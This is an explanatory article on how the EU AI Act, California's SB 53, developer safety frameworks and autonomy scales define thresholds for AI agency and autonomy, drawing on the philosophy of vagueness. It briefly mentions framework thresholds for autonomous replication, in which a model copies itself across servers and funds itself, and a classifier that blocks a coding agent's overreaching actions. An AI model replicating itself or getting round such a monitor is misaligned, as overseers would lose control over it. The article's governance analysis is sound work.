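# How AI regulations and frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for agency and autonomy

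## Agency, autonomy and the parts of a threshold

An *AI agent* is an artificial intelligence system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Systems do this to very different degrees, and no natural boundary separates agents from other systems. Laws and company policies still need *thresholds*, the points at which a duty begins, such as a duty to test a model, report on it or guard it against theft. Legislators in the European Union and California have written AI thresholds into law, and the companies that build the most capable models have published their own in policies usually called *safety frameworks*.

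Many of these thresholds concern autonomy, which has several meanings in this literature. A threshold set for one meaning can be useless for another.

### Three meanings of autonomy

*Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment, but its criteria are disputed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. An older definition by Wooldridge and Jennings gives an agent four properties: independence of execution, the ability to communicate with humans, the ability to perceive and act, and goal-directedness. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that independence and goal-directedness, the two properties AI researchers came to focus on, do not capture the whole concept of agency. Wooldridge and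 Jennings also list these two properties separately, and a system may have much of one and little of the other.

Agency also comes in degrees. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes the degree depend on the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and autonomy, so autonomy is one component of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly uses a definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which agents perform goal-directed actions with limited external control. Because its experiments vary autonomy and hold the other components of agency fixed, the paper uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, though it denies that they are synonyms.

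*Autonomy in operation* is how far a deployed system acts without human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that a developer can make separately from decisions about the agent's abilities. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes calculations unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps consulting its user has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) puts agency and autonomy on independent axes. On its account, an extra tool raises agency only if it lets the system accomplish more in the task at hand, while autonomy depends on the role the user keeps.

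*Autonomy as capability* is what a model could do without human help if someone gave it the tools and the permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares this to an employee who is fully able to do a job alone but still has to ask for approval first. Reviewers who follow the framework assess what an agent can do before they decide what it may do. The assessment sets the upper limit on the autonomy they can permit. If the risk at that limit is unacceptable, they permit less autonomy without changing their assessment of the agent's capability.

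### One coding assistant

Claude Code is a program that lets one of Anthropic's models read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user picks a permission mode, which determines the actions the model can take without approval. Suppose a programmer wants to find out why some software keeps failing a test and have the fault fixed. In Manual mode, the program stops before most file edits, commands and network requests and waits for the programmer to approve each one. In auto mode, the routine prompts disappear, and a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead and blocks those that go beyond the request. Some prompts can remain, for instance where the user has written a rule requiring one, but otherwise the programmer can leave the task running overnight and check the result in the morning.

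A programmer can switch a running session between these modes with a keyboard shortcut. Switching to auto mode increases only the system's autonomy in operation. The goal is still to repair the code, and the tools and the model's ability to finish the job unaided stay the same. If the programmer stays in auto mode but substitutes a weaker model, autonomy as capability falls and the permissions don't change. Removing the command line and the network connection reduces the system's agency, at least on Feng and colleagues' account.

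The vendor can also change the setting. In February 2026 Anthropic described manual approval as the default in Claude Code. Recent versions start in auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, unless the user or an organisation has chosen otherwise.

Anthropic's February study also measured how much freedom people give the program. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newcomers, so less prior approval does not necessarily mean less supervision. The 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had estimated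 that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a human nearly five hours.

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. Comparing METR's five hours with Anthropic's 45 minutes does not establish this by itself because, as Anthropic points out, the first is the time a human would need and the second is the time the program ran. The longest runs lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, which is somewhat better evidence that the autonomy people allow changes separately from what models can do. But the number of users was growing quickly over the same months, which could have obscured a jump, and the figures come from one company's data on one product.

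### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

A well-known textbook definition by Russell and Norvig counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Few people who want rules for AI agents have thermostats in mind, but nearly all of them have in mind a coding assistant that works overnight. Between these two are a robot vacuum cleaner, a chatbot that answers questions, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, and the same coding assistant in Manual mode. Competent speakers hesitate or disagree about whether some of these are agents.

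These are *borderline cases*, to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A term with borderline cases is vague. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall, for whom the question "is he tall?" has no absolute answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A case is relative if the available methods cannot settle it but a better one might. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, consult a weight-for-height chart. A case is absolute if no possible method could settle it, because the word itself is indeterminate. AI raises questions of both kinds. It may be unclear whether a given model can copy itself to another server only because nobody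 has run the right test, while it may remain unclear whether the web-searching chatbot is an agent even after every fact about the chatbot is known.

Vague terms give rise to the *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, one more grain will not turn it into one. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out, an argument of this form needs an ordering along a dimension that decides whether the term applies, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a term that is true at one end and false at the other. The row from thermostat to overnight assistant is too coarse for this, and it mixes several dimensions. The number of actions that an assistant takes between one human approval and the next does better:

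1. An assistant that needs approval after every action does not operate autonomously.
2. If an assistant that needs approval after every *n* actions does not operate autonomously, neither does one that needs approval after every *n* + 1 actions.
3. Therefore, an assistant that needs approval only after every million actions does not operate autonomously.

The conclusion is absurd, yet the first premise looks plainly true and each application of the second looks harmless, since one extra action hardly matters. The argument also works in reverse, starting from the premise that the assistant with a million unapproved actions is autonomous and concluding that the one with constant approvals is too. Most philosophers reject the second premise. In classical logic, however, if that premise is false, autonomy begins at some exact number of actions. *Epistemicists* accept this and hold that nobody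 can know the number. Most other theorists hold that there is no fact of the matter in the middle of the series. Either way, nobody can work out the number from how people use the word "autonomous". Adding a middle category of "partly autonomous" systems does not help much, because that category has two boundaries and each raises the same problem.

A rule-maker can choose a number. Philosophers call this *precisification*, which means replacing a vague boundary with a sharp one that usage does not fix. The word "child" is vague, and a speaker cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would assume the speaker was adapting the word for a special purpose. A precisification is therefore neither true nor false in the borderline region, but it can be better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness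 as the standards. A conservative cut-off divides only the borderline cases and leaves the clear ones as they were. A definition of "agent" that included thermostats would do badly by this standard, though a rule-maker may accept some loss of conservativeness to get a simpler or more useful line.

### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold in a law or policy has four parts: the property the rule measures, the cut-off on that property, the test used to decide which side of the cut-off a case falls on, and the consequence of falling on that side.

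When legislatures set an age of majority, for example, they care, roughly, about whether a person is mature enough to manage their own affairs. Maturity is vague and hard to measure, so the law uses age as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is about. The cut-off in many countries is eighteen years. The test is checking a birth certificate or passport. The consequence is a change in legal position, such as the power to sign a binding contract without a parent.

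Each part can change or fail while the others stay the same. A parliament that lowers the age from twenty-one to eighteen changes only the cut-off. A forged passport defeats the test. Age can also be a poor guide to maturity, as it is for a level-headed seventeen-year-old who cannot sign a lease, even when the test is accurate and the cut-off has not moved. Two people born a day apart are almost equally mature, but the law treats them differently for one day because the legislature has placed a cut-off in a sorites series, where neighbouring cases barely differ. A speed limit has the same structure but a less reliable test, because a radar gun has a margin of error and a birth certificate has almost none.

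### Who writes thresholds for AI

Legislators write some thresholds. The term *frontier model* usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which is a vague definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the text of which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it precisely. Under the Act, a *foundation model* has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic. The property is computing power, which serves as a proxy for capability. The test adds up the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The consequences include duties for the developer to publish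 a transparency report when it deploys the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state, in most cases within 15 days.

The Act's second threshold applies to companies. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, and has further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year. In its recommendations, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Act's list of definitions has no entry for autonomy, though it defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", a phrase close to the one in the EU's AI Act.

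Standards bodies also write thresholds. The best-known example is J3016, in which the Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as a scale that can anchor both regulation and industry practice. Such a standard defines the property and the cut-offs, and any legal consequence comes from whoever adopts it.

Developers are the third group that sets thresholds. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links the capabilities of its models to tests and safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies,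 nine of which contained capability thresholds. The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Some also cover autonomous replication, where a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep itself running.

A typical framework has all four parts, though they look different from those in a statute. The property is a capability, so autonomy here means what the model could do, whatever permissions its users grant. The cut-off is usually a description in words, though METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The test is a set of evaluations that the developer runs before deployment, during training or afterwards. The consequence may be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training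 adjusts and that a thief would need to copy), limits on how the company deploys the model, or a halt to deployment or development.

These documents now depend on one another. California requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is guidance under the AI Act, asks its signatories to define measurable *risk tiers* based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In both cases, public rules require a threshold, but the developer still chooses the cut-off.

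## How the EU AI Act defines AI systems by "varying levels of autonomy"

Apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, so its first threshold is the definition of that term. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains that the phrase about autonomy means AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

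The recital's explanation combines two meanings of autonomy. Independence from human involvement is autonomy in operation, while a capability to operate without intervention is closer to autonomy as capability. The word "designed" in Article 3(1) partly connects them, because it makes the test depend on how the provider built the system, not on how a particular customer runs it. A programmer who switches a coding assistant from auto mode to Manual mode therefore doesn't take it outside the definition. However, neither the article nor the recital gives a cut-off. "Varying levels" sets no minimum, and "some degree" could mean anything above zero.

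### The OECD's wording and the EU's

The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The OECD's original definition of an AI system covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and added that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Member countries approved a new version of the definition in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) then published a memorandum explaining it.

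The OECD explained why it changed the definition. Objectives no longer have to be human-defined and may be implicit, because a large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The verb "infers" now describes how a system gets from input to output. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The last sentence now states that different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness, because the old wording might suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time, which OECD members had not intended.

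EU legislators adopted the inference clause, the implicit objectives and the new type of output, but kept the older phrase "varying levels of autonomy". They also used it in a sentence about a single system, which makes it easier to misread as requiring each system's autonomy to vary. On that reading, the Act would cover a coding assistant with several permission modes but not a spam filter that always runs unattended. Recital 12 rules out this reading because it requires only some degree of autonomy, which a system with one fixed level still has.

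### What the Commission counts as autonomy

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The Commission released a first version in February 2025 and formally adopted the text on 29 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5053. The adopted *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) list autonomy as the second of seven elements in the definition and cover it in paragraphs 14 to 21. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

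Paragraph 14 repeats the recital, and paragraph 15 ties autonomy to inference, on the ground that a system's capacity to generate outputs brings about its autonomy. Paragraph 16 describes two extremes, a system in which people operate every function by hand and a system that runs without any human involvement. Paragraph 17 sets the cutoff right next to the manual extreme, excluding only systems "designed to operate solely with full manual human involvement and intervention".

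Paragraph 17 adds that human involvement can be indirect, for instance where automated controls let people delegate or supervise operations. The examples in paragraph 18 make it hard to read this as excluding systems that people merely supervise, though paragraph 17 alone might suggest that. A system has enough independence if a person enters the input by hand and the system then generates an output by itself, provided that nobody controlled the output manually or specified it "explicitly and exactly". An expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, also has enough independence when it produces a recommendation from what a user enters.

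This is a very low bar. On a literal reading, even a pocket calculator passes, because its user specifies the calculation and not the answer. The law firm Linklaters objects in *EU*, its commentary on the guidelines, that most computer programs run automatically once written. It wrote the commentary in Microsoft Word, which needed no continuing intervention from Microsoft. The European Commission might reply that the relevant human is the user and not the manufacturer, but that would exclude only the few programs whose users determine every output.

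Under paragraph 19, autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, whether or not the system uses machine learning. Paragraph 20 concludes that autonomy is a necessary condition for being an AI system. The Commission writes there that systems with "some reasonable degree" of independence fulfil this condition, while the recital has only "some degree", which excludes only systems with no independence at all. The added word suggests that a system could have a little independence and still fail, but the Commission gives no example of such a system and no way to tell what is reasonable. A provider could cite the word to argue that a simple program falls outside the Act, but the argument would be weak, because guidelines cannot amend the Act and paragraph 18 supports the lower threshold.

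The coding assistants in the sorites series, ordered by how many actions each takes between human approvals, all have the autonomy that Article 3(1) requires. Even the assistant that needs approval after every action meets the requirement, because it composes each edit itself without anyone having specified the edit exactly. Most speakers would still deny that this assistant operates autonomously.

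The definition also does not rank AI systems by their autonomy. A spam filter and an agent that works overnight both meet the autonomy condition, and Article 3(1) treats them the same. The European Commission comes closest to a ranking in its guidelines, where it distinguishes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions by their level of human involvement. A recommendation to hire a candidate, for example, becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. But the Commission describes predictions as needing the least human involvement and decisions as the result of a process with no human intervention, so it is unclear which of the two involves people least. No duty depends on the order. Paragraph 21 of the guidelines mentions the level of autonomy as a consideration in designing human oversight, but that requirement applies to high-risk systems, which already meet the definition.

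### Inference and the exclusions

Almost every program passes the test of autonomy, so the European Commission relies on inference, which it calls indispensable, to separate AI from ordinary software. Inference refers chiefly to the phase in which developers build the system, and not only to producing an output from an input, which all software does. In that phase, developers may use machine learning, which derives a model from data, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that human experts have encoded. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

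A spam filter is an example of the first family. It learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam and applies them to new messages, so nobody writes its rules. The second family is harder to reconcile with the recital because people do write an expert system's rules. The difference has to lie in the engine, which combines those rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. That distinction is thin, and Linklaters points out that all computer programs use logic and that some expert systems are just deterministic tools. The guidelines themselves give early medical diagnostic expert systems as an example of AI in paragraph 39 but refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in paragraph 55.

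From paragraph 40 onwards, the European Commission describes four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition. It acknowledges that some of them can infer, but only narrowly, with a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This standard requires more autonomy than paragraph 18 does. It is also in tension with paragraph 23, under which a system can qualify without learning or adapting after deployment.

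The first kind of excluded system aids mathematical optimisation. In one example, machine learning approximates cloud physics or turbulence inside a conventional weather model, so that the forecast takes less computing time. In another, a model predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate power and bandwidth. The Commission excludes these systems because they improve computational performance and don't adjust their decision-making "in an intelligent way". Linklaters finds this odd, since many AI tools only solve optimisation problems, and complains that the exclusion depends on a subjective view of a system's purpose rather than on its technology. The complaint is a strong one because, under paragraph 61, providers should look at a system's architecture and functionality. A neural network that is excluded from the Act when used in a weather model could be covered when used in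 a product that issues flood warnings.

Basic data processing is the clearest exclusion. It covers software that follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle, such as a database query for all customers who bought a product last month. A dashboard that charts sales by region is also excluded, because it presents the figures without recommending which products to promote.

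Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good solutions when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the player. Such a program can play a whole game by itself and choose moves its programmer never foresaw, so it has more than enough autonomy to meet that part of the definition. The Commission excludes it because it hasn't learned from data. Yet minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that do count as AI.

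The last excluded category is simple prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or one that predicts a share price from its historical mean to give more advanced models a baseline. The Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance. Unlike the test for heuristics, which is based on how a system works, this test is based on what the system achieves.

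### Four cases

The table applies the seven elements to a spreadsheet macro that totals overdue invoices and sends email reminders, a logistic regression that scores loan applicants, a language model chatbot, and a coding agent that works overnight without supervision.

| Element | Spreadsheet macro | Credit-scoring regression | Chatbot | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
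| Some autonomy | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | No | Usually no | Varies by product | Varies by product |
| Objectives | Explicit, in the code | Explicit, to fit past loans | Largely implicit, from training | Implicit, plus the task the user sets |
| Inference | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Listed type of output | A decision, arguably | Prediction | Content | Content and decisions |
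| Can influence an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system? | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The macro falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system only because it does not infer. Its owner can schedule it to run indefinitely without supervision, which gives it a good deal of autonomy in operation, but a person wrote every rule it follows. The European Commission lists standard spreadsheet software without AI features as basic data processing. If the owner added a step in which a language model drafts each reminder, the system would meet the definition, even though it ran no more independently than before.

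The chatbot passes even though it waits for a person to type, because the person doesn't specify the answer. The guidelines also cite language models as an example of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting the next piece of a text. But a chatbot that matches keywords to a list of prepared replies would fail, like the macro, because it follows rules that people wrote.

The agent meets the definition on the same grounds as the language-model chatbot. It can do far more to its surroundings, and it may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at them, but the definition does not depend on these differences. In a European Commission (2026) press release on transparency rules, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen names both chatbots and AI agents as AI systems that interact with people. The Slovenian communications regulator also starts with whether a system counts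 as an AI system. In AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, an interactive system has to meet Article 3(1) before the duty to tell users about it can arise.

### Logistic regression and credit scores

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event from a weighted sum of known facts. Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's probability of default as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 4d + 1.2m. Here d is the applicant's debt as a share of annual income, and m is the number of payments missed in the past year. Someone who owes half a year's income and has missed one payment has a z of 0.2 and a probability of default of about 55 per cent.

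Whether the program meets the definition in Article 3(1) depends on where the numbers −3, 4 and 1.2 came from. In a regression, a fitting procedure selects the values that make the lender's records of past loans most probable. This fits the European Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. If a committee of loan officers had instead chosen the same three numbers by judgement, the program would produce the same scores with the same independence from human involvement, so neither its autonomy nor its behaviour in use would distinguish it from the fitted version. It would still most likely fall outside the Act, because people alone would have defined its rules.

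So far the regression looks like an AI system, but paragraph 42 of the guidelines may exclude it. That paragraph excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is outside the Act, or only that tools for speeding up established methods like regression are. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, repeats the sentence almost unchanged and doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

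Annex III of the Act lists evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that the financial sector has focused significantly on this entry. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system has to meet Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk. On the broad reading, then, a bank that scores applicants with a neural network would have all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that uses a regression for the same decisions would have none, and the applicants it refused would have less protection.

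The Commission gives the broad reading some support by treating long-established use as a sign that a system does not go beyond basic data processing, since lenders have used logistic regression for decades. But paragraph 46 defines basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, and a fitted regression has learned its weights. The weather and satellite examples after paragraph 42 also concern faster computation, which is not the purpose of a credit score. The exclusion of simple prediction doesn't obviously help the bank either, since its examples are mostly averages, and a regression that weighs debts and missed payments predicts better than an average. The narrow reading fits the Act better, and a bank that relied on the broad one would be taking a risk, although nothing in the guidelines rules the broad reading out.

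### The criticism and the case for flexibility

Linklaters considers it impossible to draw a clear line between AI and other software, but argues that the Commission's guidelines leave the grey area larger than it has to be. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is clearly AI and the arcade game Frogger clearly isn't, but there is no exact point between them at which complex software becomes AI. The firm is especially critical of the guidelines for treating many years of use as a reason to exclude software, which it calls "hardly a principled basis". Every technique eventually becomes old, so this test would end up excluding neural networks even if their effects on people hadn't changed.

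As an alternative, Linklaters suggests a presumption that only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count as AI for the time being. This would be a simple way to make the definition more precise. It would cover the credit-scoring regression and exclude expert systems, ending the argument about them. But the Commission could hardly have adopted this presumption in guidelines, because recital 12 expressly names logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning.

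The European Commission defends its looser approach by pointing to the same recital, which calls for a definition flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological developments. It argues that AI systems are too varied for an exhaustive list and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025) reports that the Commission also says the guidelines will "evolve over time". The unattended agent is good evidence for this view because it falls within Article 3(1) without amendment, whereas a list of techniques or products from 2024 might have missed it.

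Flexibility is a less convincing reason to leave the lower boundary unclear, because the disputed methods there are old. Logistic regression was in use long before the Act, and future developments will not clarify whether the legislators meant to include it. The Commission could have answered that question without committing to any view about later technology.

Both sides agree that the uncertainty will often do no harm. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act. Linklaters expects most heavily regulated uses to rely on sophisticated technology that is clearly AI, so the question matters little in practice elsewhere. Credit scoring is an exception, because a simple method is good enough for a high-risk use. The same problem could arise wherever an organisation sorts people with a short formula fitted to past cases.

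### Revisions and court cases up to December 2026

Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, still has its original wording. The amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changes the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The guidelines of July 2025 also appear to be current. The Commission's May 2026 draft on high-risk systems refers to them, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments in November, mentions no replacement. The newsletter does report that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future work.

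A footnote in the guidelines exempts systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 under the Act's transitional rule, but the Omnibus has since changed that date for some uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it is now 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. High-risk systems in service before then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender with an old regression may not need to know its status under the Act for years.

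The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, deals with Google's Gemini chatbot, but the case is about copyright. Two references from the Sofia District Court invoke the AI Act, and Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes they are the first to do so. In one, which Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) summarises, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer demands an explanation of how its software calculated the charges. If that software only applies the tariff in the contract, it resembles the spreadsheet macro and would not meet the definition's inference requirement. But the 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*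 (2025) concern consumer law and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and none is about whether the software is an AI system.

The second reference comes closer. It arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The first of its ten questions is whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The wording treats automation and AI as alternatives, although a program can generate outcomes automatically without inferring anything in the sense of recital 12. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* listed the case as pending in August 2026. The Court could answer the question without interpreting the definition, because the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems for judicial authorities, and on a literal reading an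 expert witness is not a judicial authority.

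## Scales that grade AI systems by level of autonomy

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act puts a spam filter and an unattended coding agent in the same class. An autonomy scale separates them by dividing the range from no autonomy to full autonomy into levels, usually five or six. The levels are *ordinal*, meaning that they have an order but not necessarily equal spacing. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger or smaller than the step from level 2 to level 3.

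A boundary set at a fixed number of actions between human approvals, such as ten or a hundred, is open to the sorites argument, because one more action hardly changes how autonomous a system is. J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard for driving automation, mostly avoids this problem by placing its boundaries where a task or duty passes from the driver to the car. The table follows the summary of J3016's six levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

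| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Nothing | Drive |
| 1: Driver assistance | One function, such as steering support | Everything else |
| 2: Partial | Several functions together | Stay engaged throughout |
| 3: Conditional | All driving under certain conditions | Be ready to take control |
| 4: High | All driving under specific conditions | Nothing while the conditions hold |
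| 5: Full | All driving under all conditions | Nothing |

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who monitors the road, levels 3 and 4 in who takes over when something goes wrong, and levels 4 and 5 in whether the car can drive everywhere or only under certain conditions. The levels don't measure how well the car drives. A car moves from level 2 to level 3 only when its maker lets the driver stop watching the road, however few mistakes it makes. The word "conditions" is somewhat vague, since a level 4 car might be limited to one motorway or able to cross a whole city.

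Scales that grade autonomy are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Such scales are harder to apply to AI agents than to cars, because an agent has many possible tasks and its user can take part in them in more ways than by steering.

### Levels based on the user's role

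The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) cites J3016 as a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper grades capability by performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Each grade can apply to a narrow task or to a wide range of tasks.

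"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately from capability, on six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A model that generates code when a programmer asks for it, for example, is a consultant. The paper lists a competent narrow system as possibly enough for this level and an expert narrow system as probably enough. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A driving examiner, for instance, might insist on a car with no automation even after self-driving cars become common.

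Only the top level of this scale, a fully autonomous system, is called an "agent". Most products sold as agents would therefore sit at a lower level, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such taxonomies, notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability more strictly. They describe the same agent at five levels of autonomy, with no change to its model, tools, computer or instructions. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

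- At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a search query or a summary.
- At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
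- At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action.
- At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence on the work.

Both scales end at level 5, but Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 system to consult humans when appropriate, while Feng and colleagues define an L5 agent as one that has no means of consulting them. An assistant that works alone for a week and then asks for a password could reach level 5 on the first scale but only L4 on the second.

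### Four dimensions in one profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general, from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (whoever it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They consider autonomy alone insufficient for governance, so they add three dimensions. Efficacy is the system's power to affect its environment, goal complexity is how far it can break goals down and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The four ratings together form the system's "agentic profile".

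| Dimension | Waymo's self-driving car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | A.3 | A.2 |
| Efficacy | E.4 | E.3 | E.1 | E.2 |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.2 | GC.3 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.1 | G.3 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude with a browser and other tools. A rule based only on autonomy would treat them alike, even though AlphaGo can only affect a game.

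Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy ratings illustrate a problem with doing arithmetic on ordinal levels. They grade an agent's impact within its environment as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the environment itself as simulated, mediated by humans or physical. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. For all other agents, if the grades in each list are numbered 1 to 3, the level in the matrix equals *impact* + *environment* − 1. Comprehensive control of a simulation (3 + 1 − 1) therefore gets the same level, 3, as constrained impact on the physical world (1 + 3 − 1). The two would be equal only if every step in both lists were the same size, which an ordinal measure cannot establish. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and accept that its weightings may need adjustment.

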